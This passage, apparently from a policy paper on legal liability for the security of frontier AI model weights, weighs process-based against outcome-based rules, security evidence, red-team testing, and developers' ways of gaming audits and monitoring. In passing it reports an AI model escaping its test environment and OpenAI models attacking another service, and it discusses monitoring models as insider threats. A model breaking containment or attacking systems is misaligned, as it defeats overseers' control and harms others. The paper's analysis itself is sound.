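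The general duty of care that senators have discussed has the same problem, as do model bills such as those from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A duty toward a developer's users would not protect strangers whom a thief attacks with a stolen model. A rule about harm from a "deployed" model would probably exclude a copy taken from storage, for the same reason that products liability does. To reach Case D, a bill should cover harm from how a developer stores a model, as well as from how it builds or sells one. Drafters could borrow wording from SB 53, which includes "storage" in its definition of catastrophic risk.

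A liability bill would also have to address the thief's role. If it required only that the developer "caused" the harm, courts could decide that the thief alone was responsible. The bill could instead state that a theft does not break the chain of causation if the developer lacked a control meant to prevent that kind of theft. This would protect the developer in Case B, whose controls were sound.

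Until a legislature adopts such a rule, people injured through the use of stolen model weights will mostly have to sue for negligence. SB 53 and the Illinois act preserve existing remedies, and they may also give plaintiffs better evidence. If a developer promised two-person approval in its published framework and then ignored that promise, the framework would show that the developer knew of the danger and considered the precaution practical.

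## Whether controls and compromises can be measured

A penalty for missing controls is useful only if those controls prevent compromises, while compromises can be penalized only if somebody notices them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from hospitals, banks and retailers. Controls seem to help when staff use them properly, but researchers have struggled to show that laws requiring them reduce breaches. Detection is least reliable against spies, who can stay hidden for more than a year. A regulator can partly avoid both problems by staging its own attacks.

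### Controls and breaches in hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed up to 5,882 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted 938 breaches. They also recorded how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital had. In the first year, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach, although they had expected hospitals with more of the technologies to have fewer breaches.

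Angst and colleagues explain this by dividing the hospitals into "substantive" adopters, which build new technology into their daily work, and "symbolic" adopters, which have it largely for show. The link between more security technology and more breaches strengthened over time among symbolic adopters but did not change significantly among substantive ones. By 2013, the model's estimated chance of a breach at the average level of investment was 38 percentage points higher for a symbolic adopter than for a substantive one. Only 121 hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group must have been small.

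However, nobody observed how any hospital used its technology. The statistical model sorted hospitals by how their breach records changed over time, and Angst and colleagues interpreted the group with the worsening record as the symbolic one. They supported this interpretation by showing that small, old and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in that group, as their theory predicted. But a small, old hospital may also have more breaches because it can't afford enough security staff.

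More technology might be associated with more breaches for other reasons. Hospitals with more to steal may both buy more protection and attract more hackers. Better tools also reveal breaches that other hospitals miss, and Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations discover only one breach in ten. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistics on security and harm can produce spurious results for reasons like these.

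The timing of security investment may matter too. Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 US hospitals over five years. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) reports that hospitals that invested before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. Kwon and Johnson also found that outside pressure weakened the benefit of investing early, which suggests that a mandate could weaken it too. But hospitals that plan ahead may be better run in other ways, so early investment may not explain the whole difference.

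Formal attestation has a mixed record. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) found that hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records had fewer breaches by outsiders at first. It found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders, who are among the main threats to model weights.

The evidence from Israel is more favorable to controls. Companies often buy security after an attack, which makes it look as if security causes attacks. Researchers used companies' answers about a cybersecurity directive to separate this pattern from the effect of the controls themselves, and found that companies that adopted more controls were less likely to suffer a breach.

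### Insurers' data and unverified claims

Insurers can compare the controls companies report with the claims those companies later file. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) summarizes one such comparison by the insurance broker. Organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals ranked fourth among the controls, behind measures such as monitoring individual computers for suspicious activity and keeping good logs.

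A rehearsal mainly prepares staff to respond after an intruder gets in, so it may partly be a sign of a well-run company rather than a cause of fewer breaches. Insurance claims also omit thefts that nobody discovers. More broadly, the broker says that controls need "comprehensive deployment and proper configuration" (quoted in Beard, 2025, *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls*). That fits the hospital studies and the earlier example of a forgotten copy of the weights.

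Companies' own accounts of their controls can be badly wrong. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 69% of US defense contractors claimed to comply with a federal security standard but only 30% passed verified assessments. The paper also classifies 292 US policy documents on critical infrastructure and concludes that they require activities such as planning and notification but seldom require evidence that the resulting defenses work.

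An inspector of weight security should therefore check both that the developer has a control and that it works. If access to the weights requires two people's approval, the inspector could try to open each copy with one employee's credentials. This would show whether the control works as designed, but not how much it reduces the risk of theft. Nobody can estimate that reduction statistically because almost no thefts are on record, so a legislator has to rely on engineering judgment about how thieves operate.

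### Security mandates and notification laws

Other researchers have measured the effects of laws rather than individual controls. The best-known estimate comes from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which found that adopting a state breach-notification law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

States adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky and colleagues could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, with 800 observations, one for each of the 50 states in each of 16 half-year periods. Their model adjusts for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

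The complaints do not separate identity theft caused by breaches from identity theft caused by, say, a lost wallet, so the estimate assumes that the laws affected only the former. It also does not show why identity theft fell. Companies may have improved their security, or people who received notices may have canceled their cards. Only improved security is likely to do much to protect model weights, because the public can do almost nothing with a notice that someone has stolen a model. The estimate also averages the effects of laws that, as Kesari (2024) emphasizes, vary. For example, some require reports to regulators, and some let companies decide whether a breach is likely to cause harm.

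One theory is that notification laws improve security because companies fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using the 2014 breach at Home Depot, a US home improvement retailer, in which thieves took 56 million card numbers. Hydari and colleagues reasoned that angry customers could easily switch only if they had a Lowe's, the main competitor, nearby. They compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over the 20 weeks around the announcement. They found no evidence that the first group lost sales or visits.

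This result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 16%, although the visits estimate does rule out a fall of more than about 5%. The comparison would not show a loss that affected all the stores equally. Still, if customers do not leave a store that lost their own card numbers, they seem unlikely to leave an AI developer whose stolen model endangers strangers.

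*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2013) compares notification laws with rules that also require security programs. Health care and finance companies were subject to such rules before most states passed notification laws, and most other industries were not. Thaw used 2,107 breach reports from 2000 to 2010, 810 of them from health care and finance. Thaw assumes that companies were complying with the notification laws after the summer of 2008. In that period, reported breaches fell about four times as fast in the other industries as in health care and finance.

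Thaw concludes that health care and finance, which were under security mandates, improved slowly because they already had good security and had less left to fix. The slow improvement might otherwise suggest that the mandates were useless or even harmful. On Thaw's reasoning, combining mandates with notification may be "as much as four times more effective" than notification alone.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both groups could eventually become equally secure and had equal reason to try. Without that assumption, a slow decline could equally mean that the mandates did little. The decline in health care and finance was also not statistically significant, and the other industries started with more breaches to eliminate. Thaw acknowledges that the ratio depends on the comparison's start date.

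Thaw's interviews with nine security chiefs indicated that rules requiring security programs made companies rely more on their technical experts, because managers could not judge what was reasonable. They also indicated that notification laws had the opposite effect. These laws do not require notice when the lost data was encrypted, so managers could order encryption without asking the experts what else the company needed.

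*What Work?*, a 2021 dissertation by Grindal, tested four regulatory interventions by looking for a change in the trend of reported breaches. It found no visible effect from a Massachusetts data security law, a 2009 federal law on health records, or the FTC's case against Wyndham. But in the year after New York introduced cybersecurity rules for financial companies, there were about 27 fewer breaches. Those rules are relatively specific and require companies to certify compliance every year. The drop could be a coincidence, though. If none of the four interventions had worked, and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one apparent success.

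Thaw, Grindal and the hospital studies all count reported breaches, and the laws themselves change what companies report. Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft instead, partly because reported breaches rise when reporting becomes compulsory, even if security is improving. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that changes in disclosure rules make counts from different periods hard to compare, and that unannounced breaches never enter the data. A new law on model weights would create the same problem. If developers reported no thefts before the law and two afterward, the law might have made security worse, or it might have exposed thefts that developers would previously have kept quiet.

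### Noticing a theft

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. The evidence is in access logs and network records, if the developer kept them and the thief did not alter them.

Intruders often stay hidden for days or weeks. In the cases that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from intrusion to discovery was 11 days. It was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, and 26 days when someone else outside the organization alerted it.

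Spies can go undetected for much longer. In September 2025 Mandiant described a campaign in which suspected Chinese hackers used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to keep access to technology companies, law firms and other organizations. The hackers went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, often longer than the victims kept their logs, so the year-long delay in Case C is realistic. All of these figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

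A large company may learn of its own breach from an outsider. Hydari and colleagues note that Home Depot appeared to know nothing of its breach for months, until the journalist Brian Krebs reported it. A company can also be slow to detect attacks by its own systems. OpenAI took nearly a week to learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Porcaro, OpenAI disclosed breaches of several other services only after further reporting by Reuters.

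How much investigators have to show depends on whether the penalty is for compromise or for harm. For compromise, they have to show that someone accessed or copied the weights, but they may never need to identify the thief. For harm, they also have to connect an injury to the stolen copy. If they seize that copy, they can compare its weights with the developer's, since light fine-tuning leaves most of the numbers nearly unchanged. If they have only its outputs, they may be unable to distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one. A fraudulent email or piece of malicious code may contain no clue to which model wrote it.

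### What a clean record proves

Even if everyone could detect every theft, a developer's record would reveal little about its security. Suppose five developers operate for ten years and nobody steals their weights. If each has the same annual risk *p*, and the thefts are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

The probability of a clean record falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. Fifty developer-years without a theft therefore rule out annual risks above roughly 6% at 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a risk of 5%. The next table shows this probability at different levels of risk. The last column assumes that people discover only one theft in five, as in the earlier worked example.

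| True annual risk for each developer | Chance of no theft in 50 developer-years | Chance that nobody discovers a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 90% |
| 2% | 36% | 82% |
| 6% | 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 36% |

If one theft in five comes to light, a clean public record is consistent with an annual risk as high as 29%.

The $250 million security program in the worked example cut the annual risk of theft from 10% to 2%. A developer without the program would still have a 35% chance of going ten years without a theft, compared with 82% for a developer with it. To show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 2%, a regulator would need 149 developer-years without a theft, or about thirty years of observing five developers. One theft in fifty developer-years would also leave the risk uncertain, because it is consistent with annual risks from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

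In practice, one could learn even less from the record, because attackers and defenses change over ten years. The developers' risks are also linked, since a flaw in software that all five use could expose them at the same time. Five clean records are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

A state can still fine a developer for a theft it knows about, but legislators could not tell from the number of thefts whether the fines were working.

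### Simulated attacks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages attacks on nuclear power plants because it cannot wait for a terrorist attack to find out whether their guards are good enough. At least once every three years at each plant, a trained team tries to reach and simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers, and NRC inspectors evaluate the plant's defense. If they find a serious weakness, the plant must promptly compensate for it, for example by posting more guards.

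Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies selected by regulators to undergo a "threat-led penetration test", normally every three years. Specialists first work out who is likely to attack the company and how. Testers then use those methods against its live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a small group inside the company knows about the test. Afterward, the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the company plans how to fix the weaknesses. The test has no pass mark, and the regulator confirms only that the company carried it out properly.

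Frontier developers already arrange similar exercises, usually called red-teaming. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was working with the security firm SpecterOps on simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard called for independent testing by expert red teams. But when testing is voluntary, the developer decides what the testers may attack and whether to publish the results.

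A statute could make such tests compulsory. The testers could try to copy a decoy file with the same size and protection as the real weights, so that a successful attack would not expose a dangerous model. If the decoy got out, the statute could let the regulator fine the developer.

Suppose the $250 million security program reduces a developer's chance of failing an annual test from 80% to 20%. A fine of about $284 million for each failure would make the program worth another $170 million a year to the developer, just enough to justify buying it. The fine would have this effect even if nobody ever discovered a real theft, and it would leave the choice of controls to the developer, as outcome-based liability does.

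A regulator could also learn more about a developer's security from a year of quarterly tests than from decades of waiting for thefts. Suppose a developer with weak security fails half of its tests, and one with strong security fails one in ten. The weak developer has a 6% chance of passing all four tests, compared with 66% for the strong one.

If every failure led to a fine, developers would want testers who were unlikely to succeed. A statute could instead fine a developer only if it did not fix the weakness by a deadline or failed a second test. Developers would then be more willing to cooperate with demanding testers, but they would have less reason to be ready for the first test. For the most serious failures, the regulator could also stop the developer from training a more capable model until the developer passed a later test.

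Testers who reach the weights prove that a way in exists, but a successful defense proves only that one team did not find one in the time it had. Twelve weeks is long for a commercial test but short compared with the years-long campaign assumed in the draft SL5 standard. Real spies may also bribe or threaten employees, which testers cannot do. And a state might be willing to reveal a valuable software flaw that nobody else knows about in order to get the weights, while a testing firm may not be willing to reveal one for a test.

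The rules of a test can leave out important threats. Guards at a nuclear plant carry real weapons, so they have to know about an exercise in advance for safety, and the exercise cannot test how they would respond to a surprise attack. NRC rules also do not require plants to defend against attacks by a foreign government. A regulator of model-weight security could hardly make the same exception, because foreign governments are the thieves it would worry about most. It could have government hackers run some of the tests, but they would then learn how to break into the developer.

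Some tests should also give the attackers an ordinary employee's account, and others should begin with a model running inside the developer's own systems. A team that attacks only from the internet would not discover what a dishonest engineer could take, or whether a model could get out of its test environment, as an OpenAI model did.

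## How developers can game each kind of rule

A developer facing a penalty can improve its security, or it can leave its weights exposed and make the penalty less likely to apply. Under a process-based rule, it can look compliant without being secure, or rewrite the standard it has to meet. Under an outcome-based rule, it can avoid finding out about thefts or hide them. These responses don't always involve bad faith, since a manager who cuts an expensive logging system may be thinking only about the budget.

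### Sham certificates and narrow audits

Software companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how they protect data. Getting one normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, promised one in days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of fabricating evidence of security controls, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved reports without checking (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*).

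Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* traces the accusation to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and contained the same typo. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain the identical wording, but if Delve wrote an auditor's conclusions, they would not explain why.

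Some customers paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certifications, and everyone involved benefited from a pass. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on the reports if they were worthless.

A frontier developer can afford a real audit, but its suppliers may not want to pay for one. If a small software vendor with access to the developer's systems has a sham certificate, a reviewer who checks only that the certificate exists will miss the problem. The vendor may not have bought any security technology, unlike the symbolic adopters in the hospital study.

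An honest auditor can also pass an insecure developer if the developer decides what the auditor examines. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", which Anthropic itself defined. A separate annual review checked whether the company had followed its own procedures. Williams and Freund explain that the February 2026 version required an outsider to review a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic itself judged the report significantly redacted.

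Illinois requires an independent auditor but lets the developer hire it, so a developer can look for a lenient one. The usual remedy is an auditor that the developer doesn't choose. A regulator could assign the auditor, pay it from fees charged to developers, and retest some of its findings. In April 2026, Anthropic took a smaller step by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, the power to approve outside reviewers.

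Assigned auditors would still come from a small pool. Anthropic argues that no well-established organizations exist to review its risk reports more broadly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI developers. The paper's own contributors illustrate how small this field is, since one has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, whoever assigns the audit. A ban on such moves would help, but it would also discourage some experts from becoming auditors.

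### Rewriting the standard

If a law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, as SB 53 does, the easiest way to comply may be to change the framework. Anthropic's changes to its framework are the easiest to study because it publishes old versions and explains its revisions.

| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ASL-3 listed specific safeguards | ASL-3 became "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" | It could adapt its safeguards as it learned more |
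| May 2025 | ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | ASL-3 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Theft by insiders adds little risk for models at this level |
| February 2026 | For models that dramatically speed up AI research, security against state-level theft "is required" | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is only an industry-wide recommendation | One developer cannot make the whole industry safe |

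The 2025 change was larger than it sounds, because insiders count as "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have ongoing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the change. It may have lowered a standard it could not meet, or it may have noticed while preparing that the old wording required more than the risk justified. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they could not check whether Anthropic's systems met the old standard.

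An earlier case is better documented because Anthropic reported it. In 2024 the company finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, which may well be true. But if a statute had set the deadline, the delay would have been a violation, and Anthropic could not have extended the interval by amending its own policy.

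Whether a developer complies can also depend on the meaning of a single word. Anthropic runs Claude in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its 2025 policy promised protection against "corporate espionage teams". *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that such a team at one of those companies could, with an executive's backing, take the weights from its employer's machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 in every cloud environment without exception. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the policy didn't cover this threat because "insiders" included people at partner companies.

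Habryka objected that this definition of sophisticated insiders would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. An auditor could find the same security at Anthropic compliant under Karnofsky's definition and in violation under Habryka's. Karnofsky concluded that the policy was probably too detailed. The 2026 rewrite, which Karnofsky led, relies more on arguments that a model is safe and less on fixed security levels.

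A developer can also avoid a strict standard by understating what its model can do. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have required expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not follow, but they worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

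Anthropic's voluntary policy is also separate from the document it wrote to comply with state law. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where legal requirements go beyond the policy. This is a reasonable way to keep the policy focused, but it would also let a developer put ambitious goals in the voluntary document and only promises it is sure to keep in the one the state enforces. SB 53 also allows changes to the enforceable document if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A legislature could require a regulator to approve any change that weakens security, but developers might then promise less from the start, and slow approvals could force them to keep outdated controls.

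### What employees can report

Employees may notice violations that an auditor misses. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its policy. In 2026 it expanded the reporting channels and added a way to make informal inquiries. SB 53 protects some employees who report problems to the authorities.

Employees can only report violations of the existing standard. An engineer who realizes they could copy the model weights without anyone's help may have nothing to report if the standard doesn't cover theft by people with their level of access. Anonymous reporters are also easier to identify when only a few dozen people know how a system works. According to WeMoral, no Delve insider came forward by name, and Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower. Employees who own shares in a developer may lose money if a security problem becomes public.

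### Not looking for thefts

Under an outcome-based rule, a developer can reduce its expected fines by detecting fewer thefts. Suppose the law fines a developer $2 billion for each theft that comes to light. The developer would detect 15% of thefts through its own logs and report them, and outsiders would expose another 5%. If the annual risk of theft is 10%, its expected fines are $40 million a year.

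| Response | Expected fine per year | Reduction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $40 million | | |
| Buy the $250 million security program, which cuts the risk to 2% | $8 million | $32 million | $250 million |
| Stop keeping useful logs | $10 million | $30 million | Less than nothing |

Poor monitoring reduces the fine almost as much as the security program does, and it saves money. The developer would still have some reason to keep good logs, because they can help staff stop a theft in progress. But that reason is weak when the thieves are spies, because their thefts may cost the developer little.

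A developer can also delay reporting by investigating slowly, since the reporting period usually starts only once the developer has reason to believe an incident has happened. If analysts record "unusual outgoing traffic" and nobody checks what was sent, the period may never start.

The law could instead require monitoring. Anthropic plans to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for threats from employees, outsiders and the models themselves. A statute could make such a system compulsory and set a minimum period for keeping the logs. That period should be well over 393 days, the average time the BRICKSTORM hackers went unnoticed.

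A rule can more easily make a developer keep logs than make it examine them properly. The developer could set its alarms so that they rarely go off. It could also alter the logs after a theft. The regulator could detect this tampering if the developer had to regularly send it a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The regulator would not need to hold the log itself, whose contents might help a thief. But a fingerprint cannot reveal an event that the developer never recorded.

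### Findings that nobody writes down

After a breach, a company's lawyers may worry that an honest investigation will help someone sue. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a separate rule protects many documents prepared for litigation. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators, hoping to keep the findings confidential.

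*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines this practice through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others from 2020 to 2022. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

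Court rulings in 2020, including one involving Capital One, made lawyers less confident that investigators' written reports would stay confidential, so they became more cautious. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and that more than 75% of cases now ended without one.

When investigators did write reports, lawyers often edited them. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several objected to written recommendations, since a company that followed only three out of nine might look negligent after its next breach. Some hired investigators who did not know the company's network, because courts seemed more likely to protect those investigators' work from disclosure. Lawyers often refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police.

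These practices make it harder for the company to fix the problem. Some lawyers thought oral briefings were enough, but an investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Several lawyers were also less willing to allow a report when the company's security had been very poor, so a regulator who relied on the existing reports would overestimate how good companies' security is.

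Fear of lawsuits can also weaken a process-based rule. Some lawyers softened security assessments written before any breach, and one lawyer told the assessors to leave a particularly bad assessment in draft. The lawyers had some reason for caution, since security firms sometimes exaggerate problems to sell more work. But an inspector who asked for the latest assessment might see only the softened version.

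The interviews show how these practices work but not how common they are, because Schwarcz and colleagues approached well-known firms and people whom other participants recommended. They took notes instead of recording, but sent participants a summary to check. The interviews also mostly concerned ordinary companies, whose customers may sue after losing personal data. The theft of model weights alone gives outsiders little basis for a suit. A developer might still fear suits from its investors or from people later harmed by the stolen model, and heavier outcome-based liability would increase that fear.

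Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of incident-response work whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. This would remove much of the reason to avoid writing down findings. But a legislature would have to list what companies must disclose, and a company could avoid collecting anything on the list.

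### The Uber breach

Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, went much further than leaving findings unwritten. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), a hacker downloaded information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers in 2014, which led to an FTC investigation. Uber hired Sullivan the next year, and he testified to the FTC about the company's security. In October 2016, hackers broke in again by a similar method. They took the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people, and nobody at Uber told the FTC. The hackers also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

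Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. Sullivan helped draft it and did not inform Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

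The breach stayed hidden for more than a year. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, ruling that Uber could not make the hack lawful by authorizing it afterward. A statute on model weights should likewise treat access as authorized only if it was authorized when it happened, so that a developer could not later relabel a theft as a "security test".

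The prospect of criminal charges may deter an individual executive more than a fine would deter a large company. But the obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way, and neither side disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. Under SB 53, a developer that faced no investigation would have no such duty if thieves took its weights and nobody had been hurt. Whistleblower protection might not have helped at Uber either, since several employees knew of the cover-up and none alerted the FTC.

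### Late reports and credit for honesty

A legislator might respond to a case like Uber's with heavy penalties for late reports, or with lower fines for companies that report themselves. The two have to be set together, so that reporting a theft costs a developer less than it expects to pay if it stays silent. In the earlier example, the fine was $2 billion and outsiders exposed 5% of thefts, so a developer that finds a theft and stays silent expects to pay $100 million. A lower fine for self-reporting, such as $80 million, would give it a reason to report the theft.

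Suppose the developer misses the deadline while its managers argue. If a late report costs the full $2 billion, the developer will do better to stay silent, because silence has an expected cost of only $100 million. A late voluntary report should cost more than a prompt one but less than $100 million, perhaps $90 million. Only developers that hide a theft and get caught should pay the full fine.

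Such a discount would also give the developer a reason to keep good logs, because a theft it failed to detect would have an expected cost of $100 million, compared with $80 million for one it found and reported. But the discount would not give the developer enough reason to prevent theft. Since each theft would have an expected cost of at most $100 million, the security program would save at most $8 million a year in fines. For the program to be worth the $170 million it requires, the full fine would have to be $42.5 billion, with a reduced fine of just under $2.1 billion for developers that reported promptly.

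These calculations leave out the customers and market value a developer might lose if a theft became public. Reporting the theft confidentially would reduce that loss, although a publicly traded developer might have to tell investors anyway.

### Thinly funded affiliates

A developer can also limit what it would pay by putting its weights in a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent company usually does not owe its subsidiary's debts. In the earlier example, the security program saved a fully liable developer $800 million a year in expected damages. If only a subsidiary with $100 million were liable, the program would save $8 million a year.

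The law could also make the parent company liable. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a large developer, which makes it harder for a company to escape the act by splitting up, but it does not require a parent to pay its subsidiary's fine. Parent liability would not cover an independent partner that stored a copy of the weights. To cover that case, a statute could hold the developer responsible for every copy it shares, though the developer might then demand control over the partner's systems or refuse to share the weights.

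### The likeliest tactics at frontier developers

A frontier developer probably has more tempting tactics than moving its weights to a thinly funded affiliate, because its researchers need constant access to the weights and it would not want to lose control of its main product. Developers themselves also seem unlikely to rely on completely fake audits, because a single inspection could expose the fakes and they can afford real audits.

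Developers are most likely to respond to a process-based rule by writing an easy standard. Doing so is usually legal and cheap, and a developer can often give a plausible technical reason for it. That reason is hard to challenge because, given the secrecy around security, few outsiders know how the developer stores its model weights.

Under an outcome-based rule, developers are more likely to monitor poorly and leave investigations incomplete than to cover up a breach as Uber did. A cover-up requires several people to risk prosecution, while a decision not to investigate further may look like an ordinary choice about staff time and may never be discovered.

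Having so few developers does make it easier for a regulator to compare their frameworks line by line, along with the number of suspicious events each one investigates. If four developers each investigated hundreds of attempts to access their weights last year and the fifth investigated three, the regulator would have reason to inspect the fifth. The comparison would work poorly if all five weakened their monitoring together.

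## Combined designs: minimum controls, safe harbors and shifted burdens of proof

A statute that combines process-based and outcome-based triggers can make developers profit less from easy standards and poor monitoring. It can hold a developer liable almost automatically if a basic lapse leads to harm, reduce what a developer owes if its security was good, or require the developer to prove after a theft that its security was sound.

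### A list of forbidden flaws

Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, explains his combined scheme for commercial software in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), an interview about his paper. US software makers usually owe nothing when a flaw lets hackers in, because their licenses disclaim responsibility. Dempsey wants Congress to override those disclaimers, mainly so that business customers can sue.

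Some flaws are mistakes that programmers have known how to avoid for years, such as shipping a product with a default password. MITRE, a federally funded research organization, tracks 934 common weaknesses in software. Dempsey would have the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, pick out those concrete enough to forbid. A company whose product contained a forbidden flaw would be liable almost automatically for the resulting harm. For other flaws, a court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have avoided the problem at little extra cost. A company could escape liability for hard-to-detect flaws by showing that it had followed sound development practices, such as testing the software with random inputs.

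The list covers features of the product because Dempsey distrusts rules about process. Under the leading federal framework for secure software, a company identifies its own risks and chooses measures to match, so a company that "lowballs the risk environment" can also choose weaker security measures. SB 53 has the same weakness because the developer writes the framework it has to follow.

A similar list for model weights could forbid unencrypted copies, storage without access logs, and systems that let one employee copy the weights without another's approval. An investigator could check for each violation without reading the developer's policies.

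Dempsey would limit liability to flaws that someone has exploited and that have caused damage. He fears that people would otherwise hunt for harmless flaws and sue over them, as some companies do with patents. That danger disappears if only a regulator can bring the case. A statute on the security of model weights could therefore let a regulator fine a developer for a prohibited security gap as soon as an inspector found it, and allow private suits only by people the stolen model had harmed.

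The protection for sound practices is the weakest part of the scheme, because it relies on the kind of process standard that Dempsey considers too vague for the list. He concedes that the federal framework needs to be made more precise first. *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) adds that a safe harbor can become a ceiling on security efforts, since a company has little reason to do more than the law requires. It also warns that large companies might lobby for expensive but not very effective requirements to keep smaller rivals out.

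### What a developer owes after it loses

A safe harbor does not protect a company that narrowly fails to qualify for it. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that one oversight could then bankrupt even a large software company. Every customer runs the same code, so one flaw exposes all of them at once, and the losses spread to people who never bought the product. The market may also depend on the company. For example, four companies hold more than half the market for software that protects individual computers from attack, and bankrupting one of them could leave its customers less secure.

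Frontier AI is also concentrated, and a single theft of weights could harm people all over the world. Damages could be capped, but Musser shows that a workable cap is hard to write. In 2020 a US government commission proposed limiting a software maker's liability to 15% of its annual revenue. If the limit applied to each plaintiff separately, a company with 425 large corporate customers could owe 6,375% of its revenue. If it applied to all plaintiffs together, the first few to win could take all the money, so plaintiffs would rush to sue.

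Musser suggests letting the company move all the claims into one mandatory class action, in which a court would divide a fixed percentage of the company's annual profits among the victims. This would work less well for stolen weights. The thief could still be using the model years later, so the court would have to hold money back for people who had not yet been hurt. Also, a developer that spent all its revenue on computing power would have no profits to divide.

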